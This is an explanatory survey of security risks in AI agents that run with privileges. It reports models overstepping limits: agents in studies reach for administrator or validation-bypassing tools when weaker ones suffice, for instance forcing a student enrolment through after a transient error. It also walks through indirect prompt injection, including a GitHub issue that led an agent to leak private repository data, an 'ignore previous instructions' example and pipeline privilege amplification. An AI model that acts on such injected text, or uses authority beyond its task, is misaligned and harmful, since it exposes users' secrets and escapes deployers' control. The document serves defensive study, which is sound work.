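# Security risks of AI agents that run with privileges: risk classes, hardening and remaining gaps

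## What a privileged execution environment is

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and continuing until it judges the task done. It acts through tools, the programs and services it can call, such as a shell that runs commands, a file editor, a web request or a trigger that starts a software build. Every tool call runs in an execution environment, which may be a developer's laptop, a rented cloud machine or an automated build pipeline. The environment has files, passwords and network connections. It is privileged when these let a program do things the environment's owner would not let just anyone do, such as read a company's source code or release software to its customers.

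An agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through the credentials and services it can reach. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, argues that many of these agents' security risks come from too much authority and don't require a new kind of software flaw. Goel assumes that the machines, interfaces and pipelines work as designed, and that an attacker cannot touch the agent's code and can only put text where the agent will read it. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker if it misunderstands a request.

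### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on the user's own machine. Suppose the user asks Codex to add a diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code. The program around the model, which Bolin calls the harness, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains a list of available tools, a description of which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current working directory and, at the end, the user's request.

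The model's reply is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call. Here the reply is a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the command's output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. With the file's text in the prompt, the model's next replies can be requests to make an edit, check whether it worked, and so on. Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls.

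The model produces text, and the harness turns that text into an action with the rights of whatever process carries it out. What an agent can do therefore depends mostly on those processes, which can have different limits. For example, Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. It does not sandbox tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which agents discover and call outside tools. Those tools have to enforce their own limits, which a user who reads that Codex has a sandbox could easily miss.

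The loop also puts whatever a command prints into the same prompt as the user's request. Each item in the prompt has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The model has learnt to respect this ranking, but that does not guarantee that it always will. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, regard such mechanisms as probabilistic at best.

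### Where authority enters

A coding agent may run in a container, a sandbox that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. The container may hold credentials in environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs when it starts them) or in mounted secrets (files that the platform places inside the container). A shell command can usually read both. Each command runs as an operating-system user, so the agent can alter any file and start any program that this user is allowed to.

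Network position matters because the container may reach internal services that a stranger on the internet cannot. Storage that outlasts the run, such as shared folders, databases and configuration files, also matters because a line the agent writes into a configuration file today may control next month's deployment. Goel derives six classes of risk from such arrangements, ranging from tools that can do more than their purpose requires to chains of individually harmless calls.

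An inventory of the container would still miss some of the agent's authority. An agent that can start a build pipeline can indirectly use whatever the pipeline holds, which Goel points out can include production credentials and the right to deploy. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the term "effective authority" for the full set of operations an agent can carry out on each resource, either directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach.

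Working out that set is an old problem. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder asked in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* how to establish whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. This requires checking whether O'Hara has permission for the file, whether O'Hara can change that permission, whether O'Hara can change the rule on who may change it, and so on.

Much of what the agent in the container can do depends on ambient authority, the authority a program has because of where it runs, without requesting or naming it for each action. For example, an agent in a container with cloud credentials can open the company's online storage while working through a stranger's code, even though nobody mentioned storage in the task.

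### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The usual answer to excess authority is the principle of least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information. Under this principle, every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In an airline's computer system, for example, a booking clerk might be allowed to make and cancel reservations for passengers whose names he can supply, but not to print the list of everyone on the flight.

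Their main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unwanted ways, so fewer programs need to be audited after a misuse. The concern about accidents applies directly to agents, since a model can choose a wrong command without anyone encouraging it to. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply the rule to the list of tools. An agent whose job is to summarise an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email, and while it has them, only the model's own refusal can prevent a hostile message from getting it to use them.

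Iyer and Babu go further and call language-model agents confused deputies by construction. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf when they lack that authority themselves. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that customers could run, and a customer could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it a licence to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

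No one had broken into the system, and Hardy traced the loss to the compiler, which ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. He observed that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. His remedy was the capability, a single token that both identifies a resource and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing records could not supply a capability for them.

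Capabilities only partly solve this problem for agents. The compiler's code distinguished between the two outputs but had no way to pass that distinction to the operating system. An agent's model generates each tool call from a prompt that mixes the user's text with text from strangers, and it may have no reliable record of whose request a given call carries out. Capabilities would still help when the user grants access to exactly the resources needed, but people often use an agent because they do not want to specify those resources in advance.

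### Indirect prompt injection

An attacker can exploit this mixing through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as a file or web page, so that the agent follows them. In Goel's example, a comment in a code repository says to ignore previous instructions and delete all files, and the agent does so.

Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an agent would not work if it ignored every instruction that did not come from its user. A tool's documentation has to change what the agent does, or the agent could not learn to use the tool. A user might also ask for a summary of an issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site where an issue is a thread about a bug or request. If the agent finds that the issue depends on another one, it may sensibly decide to summarise both. On their account, this differs from an attack in where the new instruction came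 from and how far it changes the task. The first is a matter of record-keeping and the second a matter of degree, and the wording of the instruction alone may reveal neither.

### One token and two tasks

Parkinson and colleagues quantify excess authority with an example. A coding assistant connects to the code-hosting site GitHub through GitHub's MCP server. The user signs it in with a classic personal access token, a string that works much like a password, and gives the token the "repo" permission. The assistant now has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work on any repository the user can access. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a classic token covers all the user's personal repositories and all those in organisations to which the user has access.

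The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. This takes two read-only tools on that repository.

In a later illustration, Parkinson and colleagues imagine a user with 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If one tool on one repository counts as one unit of authority, the user's token grants about 2,000 units (40 tools × 50 repositories), of which 800 can write. The summary needs two. The count is rough because some tools may not act on a repository at all, and GitHub would refuse some writes in a project that the user does not control. Even with such corrections, the token would grant far more authority than the summary needs.

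Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated one way an injected instruction can use authority that the user's request does not need. Anyone may open an issue on a public GitHub repository, and researchers at this security company planted instructions in an issue on a demonstration repository. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, the agent collected material from the account's private repositories and put it in a public pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The material included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and his salary. The user's request did not require access to the private repositories or permission to open a pull request. An attacker with other aims could have tried the agent's other write tools, for instance to alter code.

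The GitHub server worked as designed. Invariant Labs describes the weakness as architectural, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reported that the demonstration relied on no bug in the server. Invariant Labs, which sells products against such attacks, reported one staged success and no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The attack also needed a permissive user, because Claude Desktop, the application used in the test, asks for confirmation of individual tool calls by default. Invariant Labs says that many users choose to always allow them.

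A narrower token would have prevented the leak. GitHub lets users restrict fine-grained tokens to named repositories and specific permissions. A token that could only read the one public repository would have given the agent no private material to take and no way to publish it. But if the user then asks the agent to fix a failing build, the agent needs write access, and the task after that may involve a different repository. Each time, the user has to issue a new token or approve an extension, so it is tempting to hand over the classic token once instead.

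Narrow, fine-grained tokens do not yet work for some jobs. GitHub acknowledges that they lack some features of classic tokens and says it is closing the gaps. One gap affects volunteers on open-source projects. According to the documentation for GitHub's self-hosted Enterprise Server, only classic tokens can write to public repositories that belong neither to the user nor to an organisation the user is a member of.

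### Why an agent differs from an ordinary program

Most programs need permissions that can be determined in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app. Its developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks, selects the permissions those tasks need and presents them to the user at installation. An analyst can examine the code to check whether the app needs the phone's contact list.

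An agent has no equivalent code to examine. The harness is an ordinary program, but it only carries out the tool calls that the model generates during the run, based on the user's request and whatever the model encounters along the way. Christodorescu and colleagues describe the agent as in effect writing many small programs as it goes. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and to touch nothing else in the user's session, but nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

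Suppose the user next asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent no longer needs to write anything, so its permissions should shrink. But the prompt now contains text from the issue, which an attacker may have written. If a system works out the new permissions from the whole prompt, the attacker can influence them. Clearing the prompt first would be safe, but the agent would lose everything it had learnt so far. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that protection systems become much more complex once running programs can request changes in authority. A general-purpose agent may need such a change with every new task, and sometimes in the middle of one.

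The web browser is a partial precedent. It also runs code that nobody could inspect beforehand, because the code arrives with each page. Christodorescu and colleagues draw this parallel and note that browsers confine each script and decide what it may read according to the site it came from. That works because the browser usually knows the address from which it loaded a script, and because the owner of the page chose to include it. The source of an instruction in an agent's prompt is much harder to establish, and often no one chose to include the instruction.

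## Risk classes found by analysing how agents are built

Nobody can inspect an agent's tool calls before it makes them, but an analyst can examine what surrounds the model, such as its tools, the machine they run on and the credentials the agent can access. Goel examines typical setups this way and identifies what could go wrong in each even if every component worked as intended.

### The model and its assumptions

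Goel describes an agent as A = (M, T, E, P), where M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the execution environment and P the agent's authority and privileges. Risk arises when P exceeds the minimum the task requires and the agent uses the excess through tool calls. Untrusted input adds to the risk because it can change which calls M generates.

Suppose an agent has to write documentation for a code repository, and its container holds a key to the company's cloud storage. This key in the agent's environment extends its privileges to storage that the task does not need. A hostile comment in the repository might lead the model to use the key through its shell tool. An engineer could intervene by removing the key, replacing the shell with a narrower tool or training the model to ignore such comments.

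Goel calls the model informal and does not derive his risk classes from it. P largely follows from T and E, so the four parts are not independent. The model also has no symbol for the task, which one must know to judge how much authority is excessive.

Goel makes four assumptions about threats:

- Agents are benign but fallible. They follow their training and instructions, but they may misread a request, make errors or fall for hostile text.
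- Attackers influence agents only through untrusted input, such as prompts, repository files and outside data sources.
- The infrastructure works as designed. An agent that broke out of its container through a bug in the operating system would fall outside the analysis.
- The risk stems from over-privileged tools, which are hard to restrict without breaking something the agent needs to do.

The last assumption is a claim about the world, while the others only limit the scope of the analysis. Goel sets software flaws aside at the start and assumes that excess authority is the fundamental problem, so his analysis cannot establish his conclusion about excess authority. It can still show that serious harm is possible without any software flaw, which matters to a company whose security team mainly looks for flaws.

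### The six classes

**Capability-intent mismatch** means that an agent's tools can do more than its deployer intended. For example, a coding agent that should only review some files uses its shell to change other files or read sensitive ones. Goel attributes the mismatch to coarse tools and deployment choices. He says the reverse problem, an agent that lacks a tool it needs, also enlarges the attack surface, but he does not explain how. The agent may improvise with a more powerful tool, or a frustrated deployer may give it one.

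**Ambient authority leakage** occurs when an agent gets surplus authority from its environment, such as a container's cloud credentials. It differs from a mismatch, in which a tool such as a shell is more powerful than the job requires. Moving the same agent and tools into an empty container would remove the surplus authority but leave the mismatch. The two problems therefore need different repairs, often by different people, since the developer who chooses the tools may not control the cloud account.

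**Indirect secret exposure** happens when a secret leaks through a side channel such as a log, an error message or a service's response. In Goel's example, an agent starts a build, the build fails, and the error log contains API keys, which programs use to identify themselves to a service. Anyone who can read the log now has the keys, even if the agent never used them or mentioned them in its reply. A filter that checks only the agent's replies would miss the leak.

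**State persistence and propagation** covers changes that outlast the agent's run, such as an altered configuration file or a new account that an attacker can use later. Stopping the agent or revoking its credentials does not undo these changes. An ordinary program may read the altered file weeks later and cause damage with its own privileges, without any language model involved.

**Prompt injection and instruction override** concerns why an agent takes a harmful action, whereas the classes above concern what it can do and what results. Researchers have studied injection in chatbots at length, but Goel argues that tools make it more dangerous because an injected instruction can lead directly to a tool call. Preventing injection would still leave the other classes in place, since an ordinary mistake can also trigger a harmful action. An agent with almost no authority can do little harm even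 when an attacker fully controls its instructions.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, classify injection as a failure of authorisation. They call it a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the authority of the human user. They distinguish two records that a secure system would keep, one of who delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from. An email inbox belongs in both, because the agent needs permission to open it and the messages inside may come from anybody. In their view, a check on a tool call has to establish whether the user's delegation covers the call and whether the content that prompted the call was authorised to do so. A credential can help verify the delegation, but it contains no information about the content.

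**Composition and chaining** covers sequences of calls that are individually harmless but harmful in combination. Goel's example is an agent that reads a file, processes it and writes the result. An attacker who controls the input file may be able to use this sequence to write arbitrary content to places they cannot otherwise reach. An engineer checking each tool separately for a mismatch would find nothing to remove. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limiting the combined effect of such calls as one of the two main unsolved problems in authorising agents, along with enforcement at the moment of the tool call.

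Goel says the classes overlap and often compound. The GitHub demonstration by Invariant Labs fits four of them. The planted issue was a prompt injection, the agent had write tools it did not need for reading issues, the token's access to private repositories was ambient authority, and the leak needed a read followed by a write. Each class suggests a different place to stop the attack.

### A coding agent and an enterprise agent

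Goel applies the classes to three kinds of agent. One is a coding agent that searches repositories, runs tests and writes documentation. It has a shell, environment variables containing keys, access to internal services and write access to a shared file system. An attacker puts suggested commands in a repository's README, the agent runs them as part of its analysis, and an outbound request leaks the company's credentials.

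Goel counts three classes here. The instructions in the README are a prompt injection, the credentials that every shell command can reach are ambient authority leakage, and the shell's ability to run any command and contact outside addresses is a capability-intent mismatch. The last label is debatable, because Goel also says that this agent needs its shell. If the shell is essential, the excess access is mainly the open network and the credentials around it, and the remedy is to change the environment. The boundary between ambient authority leakage and capability-intent mismatch thus depends on how narrowly someone defines the agent's purpose.

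Another of Goel's agents assists developers throughout a company and runs with the company's own credentials, which give it access to proprietary source code and internal services. An employee without access to a repository can still get its contents by asking the agent, which does have access. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. An attacker who takes over an employee's account can also ask the agent for material, without having to hide instructions in a file.

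The main risks in this scenario are mismatch, ambient authority and composition. The agent can reach far more than any one user should, every request carries the company's credentials, and the agent can send confidential material out of the company by retrieving, summarising and sending it in sequence. Goel cites the reported ROME incident as a real case of an agent acting as an insider threat in this way. He proposes on-behalf-of tokens, which let the agent act for a particular user within that user's permissions. These would stop employees from using the agent to gain access they don't have themselves, but an attacker with a stolen account could still get whatever its owner could.

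### Pipelines as privilege amplifiers

In Goel's remaining scenario, an agent reads a repository and its history, starts build pipelines and reads their logs. The agent runs in a sandbox, so it appears to be the safest of the three.

The agent must still be able to send one kind of request out of the sandbox, a request to start a workflow. The pipeline service accepts it and starts a new process elsewhere, with production credentials, network connections and permission to deploy. The sandbox restricts the agent's own process but not the new one. The agent has therefore caused something its own environment would have blocked, which is why Goel calls pipelines privilege amplifiers.

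How much the agent gains depends on how much it controls what the pipeline runs. If it can only start a fixed workflow on code that people have already reviewed, it gains little beyond choosing when the workflow runs. But Goel's agent can also write scripts that the workflows execute, so it can use the pipeline's credentials for purposes that no one approved. Any token printed in the logs also becomes available to the agent.

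Goel lists indirect secret exposure, state persistence and composition as the main risks here. In his example, an agent follows malicious comments in a pull request and triggers a deployment without proper approval, leaving a backdoor or misconfiguration in production. He adds that an agent can bypass a deployment's usual approval steps by starting several workflows in succession.

Other agents run inside the pipeline from the start. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents that review pull requests and fix failing tests within GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service. They inherit the workflow's privileges, which include a token for the repository and a shell on the machine that runs the job. Some configurations also let them trigger other workflows, through which they can gain additional privileges.

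Removing the agent's tools would still leave some risk. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which characterises 1,033 AI-assisted components from real pipelines, distinguishes two patterns. In one, a stranger's text reaches the agent's prompt and influences its actions. In the other, the text influences the agent's output, which a later script in the workflow uses. For example, an agent that only suggests labels for new issues may have no tools, but if a script inserts the label into a command without checking it, whoever wrote the issue can influence a process that runs with the pipeline's rights.

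### Mitigations and their ratings

Goel pairs each class with a few measures, which he calls indicative and not exhaustive.

| Risk class | Measures paired with it |
|---|---|
| Capability-intent mismatch | Least privilege, capability-based access control |
| Ambient authority leakage | Isolation of credentials, explicit authorisation for each operation |
| Indirect secret exposure | Removal of secrets from logs, error handling, output filtering |
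| State persistence and propagation | Immutable operations, audit trails, isolation of state |
| Prompt injection | Input validation, instruction hardening, sandboxing |
| Composition and chaining | Validation of each operation, policy enforcement from end to end |

Some of these pairings need qualification. Goel lists sandboxing as a defence against prompt injection, but he also writes that sandboxing alone cannot prevent it. Both statements can hold if the sandbox is meant to limit what an injected instruction achieves. Validating each operation is also a weak defence against composition, since by Goel's definition no single call in a harmful chain is unsafe. Preventing such chains would depend mostly on the end-to-end policy, which has to account for what the agent has already read and done.

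He then rates six strategies on security, autonomy, usability and latency, the delay a strategy adds. A high rating is good on every scale except latency, where it is bad.

| Strategy | Security | Autonomy | Usability | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | High | Low | Medium | High |
| Sandboxing | High | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Policy gates | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium |
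| Output filtering | Low to medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Input validation | Low to medium | High | High | Low |
| Scoped tokens | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings are Goel's judgement, which he calls qualitative and dependent on context, and he reports no measurements to support them. He rates the delay from input validation as low, but in his own small experiment, content filtering, a form of input validation, caused by far the largest delay of the four defences he tried.

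His reasons are more informative than the ratings. Human approval can catch strange behaviour, but people tire of approving requests, and approval does not prevent errors within an operation they have already allowed. A policy gate allows or refuses tool calls by fixed rules outside the model. Someone has to write those rules, and a mistake in them can block legitimate work or leave a security gap. Output filters are easy to add to an existing system but miss secrets that leak through changed files or build products. Scoped tokens, which are valid only for stated operations on stated resources, limit the enterprise agent in a principled way but need infrastructure to issue and manage them.

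Since no single strategy covers every risk class, Goel recommends combining them. A sandbox with a policy gate restricts both where the agent's code runs and which calls it may make. For high-risk operations, he would combine the sandbox with human approval. He also advises deployers to log every tool call, limit how fast an agent can act, and assume some of its input is hostile.

### The OWASP list

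The best-known practitioners' list is the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks. OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 experts to compile it. The entries below follow the descriptions in *Agentic Security*, a presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the list's leaders. Some entries correspond only partly to risks in Goel's analysis.

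| OWASP entry | What goes wrong | Closest of Goel's classes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text changes what the agent tries to achieve | Prompt injection |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Capability-intent mismatch, composition |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses inherited or leaked credentials | Ambient authority leakage |
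| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, prompt or agent brings in harmful behaviour | None |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Capability-intent mismatch, in part |
| Memory and context poisoning | False content in the agent's memory affects later tasks | State persistence, in part |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | None |
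| Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Composition, in part |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | None |

Goel's assumptions exclude most of the risks that OWASP adds. He assumes that agents are benign and infrastructure works, so he has no class for rogue agents or tampered tools. His model also has only one agent, so it leaves out failures that spread between agents. Sotiropoulos gives the example of a security system in which one agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack. The other agents trust its alert and start shutting down services, which causes an outage.

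In the entry on human trust, Sotiropoulos imagines a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because an AI assistant says it has verified the policy requirements. Goel rates human approval highly for security and mentions fatigue as a weakness, but a well-rested reviewer can also fail if their only information comes from the agent whose action they are reviewing.

Goel covers some risks that OWASP's ten entries do not single out, such as secrets escaping through logs and error messages. OWASP's entry on memory concerns what the agent itself will later recall, whereas Goel's class also includes a configuration file that only a deployment system will read. Goel also explains how a confined agent gains authority by starting a pipeline, which a reader of OWASP would have to piece together from the entries on tool misuse and privilege abuse.

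The two schemes can also classify the same event differently. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the GitHub demonstration as its example of a supply chain vulnerability. But the GitHub server worked as designed, and the attacker only had to write an issue. A company that relied on the supply chain label might respond by verifying the server's publisher and version, which would not have stopped the leak.

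### Privilege escalation as a single definition

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining privilege escalation. It assumes that each user request q has a minimal set of actions T_q that would fulfil it. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action τ outside that set (τ ∉ T_q). Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, along with all their arguments.

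An attacker can change the arguments an agent passes to its tools without changing which tools it calls. In one of their tests, a homeowner asks an agent to grant his daughter access to the front door and says that her ID is in a recent message. An attacker has tampered with the message so that the agent takes the ID from the attacker's text. The agent calls the right tools in the right order but grants access to the wrong person. Comparing only the tool names with the request would reveal nothing unusual.

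Ji and colleagues' definition includes a symbol for what the task requires, T_q, which Goel's model lacks. They say that an oracle defines T_q, meaning that they take the correct answer as given, and they acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. The definition can therefore specify exactly what a violation is, but a running system may not be able to use it to determine whether the next call is one.

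Their list of attacks comes from going through every type of event in their model. Three of these bring information to an agent: a user's query, a tool's result and text retrieved from a database. The other two are things an agent does, sending a message to another agent or calling a tool. An attacker can exploit each of them, which gives five routes:

- A malicious user can give the agent harmful instructions directly.
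- A tool can return text containing an injection.
- A database can contain poisoned text that the agent later retrieves.
- An agent can persuade a more privileged agent to act for it.
- An untrusted third-party agent can misuse its own tools.

The fourth route is a confused deputy attack in which the deputy is an agent. Ji and colleagues demonstrate it with a search agent that cannot open the front door itself, so it asks a trusted agent that controls the lock, which opens the door. Goel's analysis of a single agent has no category for this attack, although users of his enterprise agent borrow its access in the same way.

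Deriving the list from a model, unlike collecting examples, shows that the list is complete within that model. But the model leaves out some of Goel's risks. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to, so the attacks they study do not include accidents. Also, if a user asks for a build, the agent starts it correctly, and the log exposes a key, the company has lost a secret, but no escalation occurred because every action was in T_q. The model represents only the result a pipeline returns, not what else it does after the agent's call.

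Goel looks at the authority an agent holds, while Ji and colleagues look at the actions it takes. Goel therefore counts an unused production key as a risk, whereas under Ji and colleagues' definition nothing has gone wrong until an agent uses it. Goel's approach suits someone setting up an agent who wants to know what to remove, and the other suits someone building a monitor that has to decide about each call as it comes. Neither covers the compromised tools and misaligned agents on OWASP's list, since Ji and colleagues also assume that tools come from a trusted source.

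### Frequency and severity

Classes like these help an engineer find a mechanism before anyone exploits it. An inspection of the sandbox, for example, would not reveal the problem in the pipeline. The classes do not show how often each problem occurs, and their overlap makes counting difficult. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP connects prompt injection to six of its ten agentic categories. Incident counts by category could therefore change considerably depending on whether the person counting recorded the cause, the misused tool or the eventual harm.

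Authors who cite a taxonomy can easily overstate the evidence for it. Goel identified his "recurring risks" by reasoning about architecture, and he states that he does not measure how prevalent they are in production. Surapani and colleagues cite his work as their first example of recent research showing that the authorisation gap is more than theoretical. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario say that OWASP's agentic risks are not theoretical, but their announcement names an incident for only six of the ten entries. One incident is enough to show that a risk is real, but it is little evidence of how common the risk is.

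OWASP's separate list for applications built on language models allows a rare comparison between expert opinion and recorded incidents. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes determined 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents determined the other 25%. Prompt injection ranked first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data.

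OWASP's explanation is that organisations work hard to block prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if practitioners overestimated the danger, or if victims often failed to notice or report an injection. The comparison also concerns models used as components of applications, and OWASP refers readers to the agentic list for models with tools and memory.

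Severity varies at least as much within a class as between classes. Ambient authority leakage might involve a token that can read one test database or a key that can delete a company's production systems. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but P differs, and an outsider can learn P only by examining the deployment. Goel lists large-scale studies of real deployments as future work.

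## Controlled experiments on how agents use excess authority

Goel also ran a small experiment to test whether the risks he describes occur when a real model controls the agent. He built an agent on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and gave it five tools for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. He wrote scenarios for four of his six risk classes and ran each scenario ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for a total of 80 runs.

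### Goel's 80 runs

To test capability-intent mismatch, Goel set a task that needed only the two file tools and checked whether the agent used the shell anyway. The defence was an allowlist of the tools the agent could call. To test prompt injection, he planted instructions in repository files, and the defence filtered the content. For ambient authority leakage, he put secrets in environment variables, and the defence removed them. In the composition scenario, pipeline scripts sent secrets out, and the defence was a policy check.

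Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent did anything beyond the intended scope of its task, such as using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data over the network.

| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs, without → with defence | Task success, without → with defence | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-intent mismatch | Tool allowlist | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% | +36.4 s |
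| Prompt injection | Content filter | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% | +3,218.6 s |
| Ambient authority leakage | Removal of secrets | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | +22.7 s |
| Composition and chaining | Policy check | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% | −207.9 s |

The content filter added almost 54 minutes, which Goel attributes to the agent retrying when it encountered filtered material. The policy check saved time because the agent made fewer exploratory calls.

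With only ten runs, a result of zero unsafe runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31% (the 95% exact interval), because an agent that misbehaves that often still has about a 2.5% chance of ten clean runs in a row. The fall from nine unsafe runs to five under the content filter (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.14) and the fall from four to none under the allowlist (p ≈ 0.09) could both be due to chance. Only the two falls from ten to none are clearly too large for chance to explain.

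Some of these results don't need statistical support, though, because an agent can't leak a secret that isn't there or misuse a shell it isn't allowed to call. Removing the secrets left nothing for the leak measure to count, so the zero mainly confirms that Goel's defence was in place. The agent still completed every run, which shows that secrets can be removed without preventing the agent from finishing a task that doesn't need them. Goel leaves the harder case, where the agent needs one of those secrets to do its job, to future work.

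The runs without defences are better evidence of how the agent itself behaves. In four of ten runs, it used a shell for work the file tools could have done. But each class has only one scenario, so the ten repetitions show how consistently one model reacts to one situation.

### Choosing between tools that all work

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studies Goel's mismatch question on a much larger scale, with 544 simulated scenarios and eleven models. Each scenario has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools, and the other three carry more authority than the task needs, such as administrator access or a way around validation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which was also one of the eleven models, checked that the standard tools were sufficient, and human reviewers then checked again. If the standard tools were not sufficient,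 choosing a more powerful one could be sensible.

Yang and colleagues call a choice over-privileged if a less powerful tool would still have been sufficient. Let U be the set of sufficient tools the agent has not yet ruled out, and let p(t) be the privilege level of tool t. Choosing tool h is over-privileged if U contains a tool ℓ with p(ℓ) < p(h). In the test, a choice is over-privileged if, within five turns, the agent calls a powerful tool before it has tried all three standard ones.

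The first call to each standard tool returns a temporary error and the second succeeds, while the powerful tools always work. In one scenario, the model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The standard enrolment tool returned a message saying that the service was momentarily unreachable and that the model should retry. Instead, the model switched to an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed the usual constraints.

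Six of the eleven models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, but it chose one in 13 scenarios after one standard tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

Agents often choose an over-privileged tool when a lesser one would suffice, as Parkinson and colleagues conclude from the six-in-eleven result, but the errors in the scenarios account for much of this. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later reran all 544 scenarios on eight models and also tried some of them without errors. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios without errors, compared with over-privileged choices in 56.6% with errors. For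 Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 6.1% and 63.4%. They did not run the error-free version on the larger hosted models.

The rerun included four of the six models that had exceeded 30%, and two of them fell below that line. DeepSeek-v3.2 went from 31.8% to 18.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 55.9% to 12.9%. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies differed in decoding, tool order and how the models were served. Llama also often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, so its low rate partly reflects unfinished tasks. The broad ranking of the hosted models held up, but I would not put much weight on the exact count of six models above 30%.

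### What changes the choice

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably teach it to prefer weaker tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such safety method to two small models. Ministral-8B's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, that rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The reason may be that the training concerns the request, and a request such as enrolling a student is harmless whichever tool the agent uses.

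Training models specifically to avoid unnecessary privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for completing tasks with standard tools. Qwen3-8B's rate of unnecessary privilege use dropped sharply, to 27.0% of scenarios, with little loss on general tests.

A simpler approach is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. In the rerun, Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10". They also tested an instruction to use the fewest permissions necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. Labels about response times, added as a control, did not lower the rate on any model.

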